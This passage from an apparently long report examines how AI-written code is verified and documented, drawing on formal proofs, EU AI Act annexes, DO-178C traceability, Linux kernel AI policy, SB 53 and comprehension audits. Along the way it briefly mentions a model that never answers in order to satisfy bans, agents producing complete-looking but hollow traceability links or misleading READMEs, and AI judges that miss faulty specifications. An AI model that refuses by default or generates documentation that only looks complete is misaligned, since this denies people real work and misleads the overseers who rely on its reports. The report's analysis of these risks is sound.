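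In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% expressed what the original text meant. A second AI can't reliably catch such errors. AI models that judged program specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells help with such problems, but the figures come from other researchers.

People can check a specification without reading the program, either by testing whether it rejects bad programs, as the shop did, or by comparing it with a trusted source. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to RFC 1950, a public standard. Python has no precise written definition, so Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents rewrite functions from Python's main implementation in Lean and test each version against the original on tens of thousands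 of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. The project has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

For now, a person usually has to make the final judgement. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents a system in which AI helps build the formal evidence that a C library meets its requirements, and people decide whether the formal statements match those requirements. The paper's estimate for this human review is ten minutes to eight hours per case. Reading the proofs would take far longer, but the review still grows with the number of things a library can do. Lim and colleagues wrote no broader tests for the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and people couldn't properly review a test of that size.

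### Why "this model is safe" is hard to specify

A trained AI model is also a program, and a processor runs it like any other. We can't prove it safe because nobody can state exactly what "safe" means. We can define a sorted list precisely, but whether a text is safe can depend on who reads it. A warning about which cleaning products produce poisonous gas will protect one reader and give another a recipe, so no rule about the text alone can separate the two cases.

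Simpler properties have the same weakness as the shop's early specifications. A model could avoid every text on a forbidden list and still express the same content in other words, and a model that never answers would satisfy almost any ban. Specifying actual harm would require modelling the people who read the answers, which is much harder than modelling Linux.

Many supporters of formal methods accept this. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay that calls for more spending on them, claims only that they would reduce the short-term danger from AI that helps attackers, not that they would solve AI safety in general. Formal methods can also prove useful properties of the ordinary software around a model. For example, a program that carries out an agent's commands could come with a proof that it never changes files outside one folder. The proof would cover every command the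 agent could give, so nobody would need to know what the agent intended.

The agent could still write a misleading research report inside that folder, and attackers can bypass the verified part. Runtime Verification analysed the theft of $292 million from the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO in April 2026 and found that every audited component on the blockchain had worked as specified. The attackers had compromised the systems around those components.

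### Changing verified code

Proofs can also help with maintenance. Lim and colleagues imagine that agents will recheck and repair a library's proof whenever somebody changes the library. A developer who breaks a proved property would find out before releasing the change, even without understanding the rest of the code. This is a strong reply to the worry that people won't be able to maintain programs that nobody has read.

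Proof works only for properties that somebody has stated. In Naur's compiler story, the additions that newcomers proposed might have ruined the design while the compiler still translated every program correctly, and a proof of correctness would not have revealed the damage.

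## Documentation required by law and by project rules

Laws and project rules can require people to record things that a proof doesn't cover, such as the reasons for a design, and can make someone responsible for them. The European Union's AI Act does this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, although these rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

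A system is high-risk if it does certain sensitive jobs listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, or is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 11 requires the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and releases it under their own name, to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

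The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain. These items would help someone who has to understand the system later:

- the methods and steps of development, including any pre-trained systems or outside tools and how the provider used them
- "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made"
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
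- how the provider tested the system, with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the relevant changes that the provider has made to the system over its lifetime

This overlaps with the decision records described earlier, but Annex IV does not require the provider to list the alternatives it rejected.

The Act also requires logs of a high-risk system's use, but not of its development, so an agent's execution log from building the system falls outside this duty. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be able to record events automatically while it is in use, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk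 systems, it doesn't specify which data to record, according to a guide by the aai-institute.

Providers must keep these operating logs for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. An investigator looking into a three-year-old decision may therefore have the design documents but no record of what the system did that day.

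### What counts as a rationale

Suppose a company has an agent build a system that ranks job applicants. Some applicants leave the field for years of experience blank, and the agent fills each blank with zero. The company could explain this choice in several ways (all invented):

| Possible entry in the documentation | What a later reader learns |
|---|---|
| "We set missing values to zero to make the data complete." | Only what the agent did |
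| "Zero gave 81.2% accuracy on 2,000 test applications, and the median gave 80.9%." | One alternative and the evidence, a difference of six applications that could easily be chance |
| "The training program rejected blanks, and zero was the first value the agent tried." | How the choice came about, if the execution log confirms it |
| "We assume that applicants who leave the field blank have no experience." | An assumption that somebody can test |

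Annex IV doesn't define "rationale", so a company might submit only the first entry. The second entry is a justification that the agent may have found only after making the choice. The third is the actual cause, and it would show that nobody had thought about what a blank means. The fourth is probably the most useful to the people the law is meant to protect. Annex IV specifically mentions assumptions about the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Experienced applicants returning from parental leave, for example, might leave the field blank because they aren't sure how to count the gap, and the company could check whether the system ranks them unfairly low.

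Before the company could explain its agent's choice, it would have to notice it. Annex IV covers only "key" design choices, and a line of code that fills in missing values looks like routine cleaning. The annex separately requires a description of data cleaning, but not the reasons for it. As with the sample size in the *Atlas* interviews, people may discover such choices only by accident.

Annex IV requires someone to sign the test reports, but it doesn't require anyone to sign the rationale or show that they understand it. Article 14 of the Act comes closest to requiring such understanding. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, which they could do without knowing why it was built that way.

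### Dates and general-purpose models

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules for | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
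| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

High-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones that run coding agents, have separate documentation duties. Annex XI, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires them to describe the model's architecture and training process, again with the key design choices and their rationale. They must give this description to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the date from which the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August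 2027 to comply.

These duties apply to the model, not to the programs or papers that people produce with it. They can still apply to autonomous research when agents do part of the work on a new model, as Claude now does at Anthropic. The company then has to be able to explain the key design choices the agents made.

### Whom the Act misses

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Claude's C compiler and the greenhouse function that drops readings of 85 both follow fixed rules, so they are very unlikely to count, even though an AI wrote all the compiler's code. One recital excludes systems whose rules only people defined. A lawyer might argue that this exclusion doesn't cover programs whose rules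 an agent wrote, but such a program would still have to infer something to count as an AI system. Other EU laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, require some documentation for ordinary software, with a focus on security.

The EU AI Act's documentation rules cover some systems that companies build for their own use. For example, a company that builds a tool to rank its own job applicants in the EU has to document it. But writing code and running experiments are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a company doesn't have to document its internal agents' work on those tasks.

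The Act exempts systems that people develop and use only for scientific research. It also exempts research and development on a system before its release, except for tests in real-world conditions. But if the training script from the overnight run later ends up in a high-risk product, then before selling it the provider must describe how it was developed. By then somebody may have deleted the execution log, which the Act didn't require anyone to keep.

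### Traceability in aircraft software

Aviation has much stricter rules. Companies usually use DO-178C, a 2011 standard, to show the authorities that aircraft software is safe enough to fly. For software whose failure could cause a crash, it sets 71 objectives, and someone independent of the developer must check 30 of them. Engineers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and be able to follow the links in both directions.

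Here is an invented requirement for a warning about low cabin pressure. (Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure as the air in the cabin.)

```
System requirement   S-12   warn the crew if cabin altitude
                            exceeds 10,000 feet
High-level           H-48   turn on the warning within 2 seconds
Low-level            L-203  read the sensor every 0.1 seconds;
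                            turn on the warning after 5 readings
                            in a row above 10,000 feet
Code                 cabin.c, function check_altitude
Tests                T-310  5 high readings: warning on
                     T-311  4 high readings, 1 normal: warning off
```

An engineer who finds `check_altitude` years later can follow the links upwards to learn that it exists to warn the crew. Following them downwards from S-12 shows whether anyone forgot to write or test the code. Five readings take about half a second, so the design also meets the two-second limit.

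The standard would probably have exposed the problem with the thermometer function. Engineers run tests based on the requirements and look for code that the tests don't exercise. At the stricter levels, they must also show that each condition came out both true and false. If no requirement mentions 85, the tests probably wouldn't use it. The engineers would then have to remove the condition or write a new requirement to ignore readings of exactly 85. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement because it doesn't follow from a higher-level one, and reviewers have to check the reason for it.

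The links show that the five readings serve the warning, but not why the engineers chose five rather than three. An agent could also generate a requirement, a link and a test for every line it had written, and the result would look complete.

Complete links also do not ensure that anyone understands how the parts work together. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, studied the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. In 2019 it reported that MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both crashes, had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The panel also found the documentation so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

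### The Linux kernel's policy

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ask for far less paperwork but expect contributors to know their code. The kernel's policy on AI assistants arrived with Linux 7.0 in 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel developer Sasha Levin had promised to write the rules down but had not committed to enforcing them.

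Every contribution to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and "be able to defend everything" they submit. They should also disclose which tools they used and for which parts, and include the prompts or a summary of them.

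For several months contributors also had to label patches, or proposed changes, that they had made with AI. In September the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still required this line:

```
Assisted-by: LLM
```

The label originally named the model too. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed dropping the name, which he considered free advertising with little useful information. According to the discussion of his patch, at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before applying patches. On the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, because contributors can deny using AI and there is no definite proof that they did.

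Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported in October that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the version then in preparation had the label, though developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. Levin proposed removing it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, opposed restrictions on tools and argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. By 5 November the requirement was no longer in the Linux kernel documentation.

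Maintainers still want to know how people made a patch, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), but contributors can explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The blog post objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. This is a loss, because the cover letter usually stays in the email archive rather than becoming part of the code's history. Studying how AI-written code ages also becomes harder. But the label recorded only that AI had helped, so it would not have told a later maintainer why the code was written that way.

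The requirement to understand the code is easier to check. A maintainer with doubts can ask the contributor to explain the patch in more detail and, if the contributor can't defend it, reject it without a detailed review. But maintainers have little time, and the guidelines don't require them to ask.

### Mathematicians, California and the laboratories

Most of Tao's recommendations on disclosure, references and responsibility come from the Leiden Declaration, which is voluntary. OpenAI's October release fell short on responsibility because it named no authors. Alpöge's release of the Riemann proof did better, although he couldn't explain much of the argument. An author can therefore follow most of the declaration without understanding the result.

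California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers some of the internal use that the EU's rules miss. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a misleading research report or a program that nobody understands would rarely cause harm on that scale.

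Laboratories' own commitments also concentrate on dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes AI self-improvement among the risks the company tracks, and provides for written reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. It does not require a person to review each piece of research by agents. OpenAI has also promised better exposition and citations in its future mathematical releases. That promise is more relevant to such research, but it applies only to published results.

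These rules also give the job of checking to very different people:

| Rule | Who answers for the work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | In most Annex III cases the provider itself, though authorities can demand the documents and impose fines |
| DO-178C | The company that seeks approval | The aviation authority, or people it authorises |
| Linux kernel policy | The person who signs off the patch | The maintainers who receive it |
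| Leiden Declaration | The authors | Referees and readers, if they choose to |
| SB 53 | The AI developer | California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership | An internal advisory group |

### Documents that nobody reads

A common objection to documentation rules is that AI can now meet them without anyone learning anything. The EU AI Act Compliance Pack Generator's *Article 11* page advertises a service in which Claude Opus writes the technical documentation, the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity from a few details about a system. The customer downloads all three as finished PDFs. Each section has a review label, but the customer decides how much to review.

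The seller fairly points out that the rules make companies collect certain facts before they can start, which exposes what they don't know. If an agent fills in the form from the code, companies could skip this step and miss those gaps. The misleading README for Claude's compiler shows what can go wrong when nobody questions the text.

Even if nobody reads the documents on the day of release, an investigator might read them closely after an accident, as people do with flight recorders. The EU can also fine companies that give the authorities incorrect or misleading information, which gives companies some reason to check the facts. The threat of a fine works well for a test result, which an authority can compare with the raw data, but much less well for a rationale such as "this method offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness", which is almost impossible to prove false.

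### Testing people instead of documents

Some people would rather test understanding directly. The kernel's maintainers can already do this by asking for an explanation, and Tao would require authors to be able to give an expert talk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* takes its title from the same idea. Storey's experience with her students and the quiz in Shen and Tamkin's study are some evidence that asking questions reveals problems that go unnoticed when the code works.

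An auditor would not have to ask about everything. If a team can't explain a share *p* of its design choices, and the auditor asks about *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Ten questions will expose a gap 89% of the time if the team can't explain 20% of its choices, but only 18% of the time if it can't explain 2%, and one of those few choices might be the one that matters. So it would be better to choose some questions by how much harm a mistake could do.

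The questions also need to be hard to pass on to an AI. A contributor who has a day to answer a maintainer's email can ask a model and send back its reply. A live conversation without AI is a better test, especially if it includes a question about a change that the documents don't discuss. For the system that ranks job applicants, an auditor could ask what would happen if the company removed the question about experience from its form. Someone who knows that the agent turned blanks into zeros will see that the system would treat every new applicant as having no experience.

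This kind of test is expensive because the auditor has to know the system well enough to judge the answers. It would also favour people who explain things well under pressure. The result holds only while the people who passed still work there and remember the system, so a company would have to repeat the test as its staff and code change. Their successors will have only the documents, which is a good reason to have the people who pass the test correct the documents before leaving.
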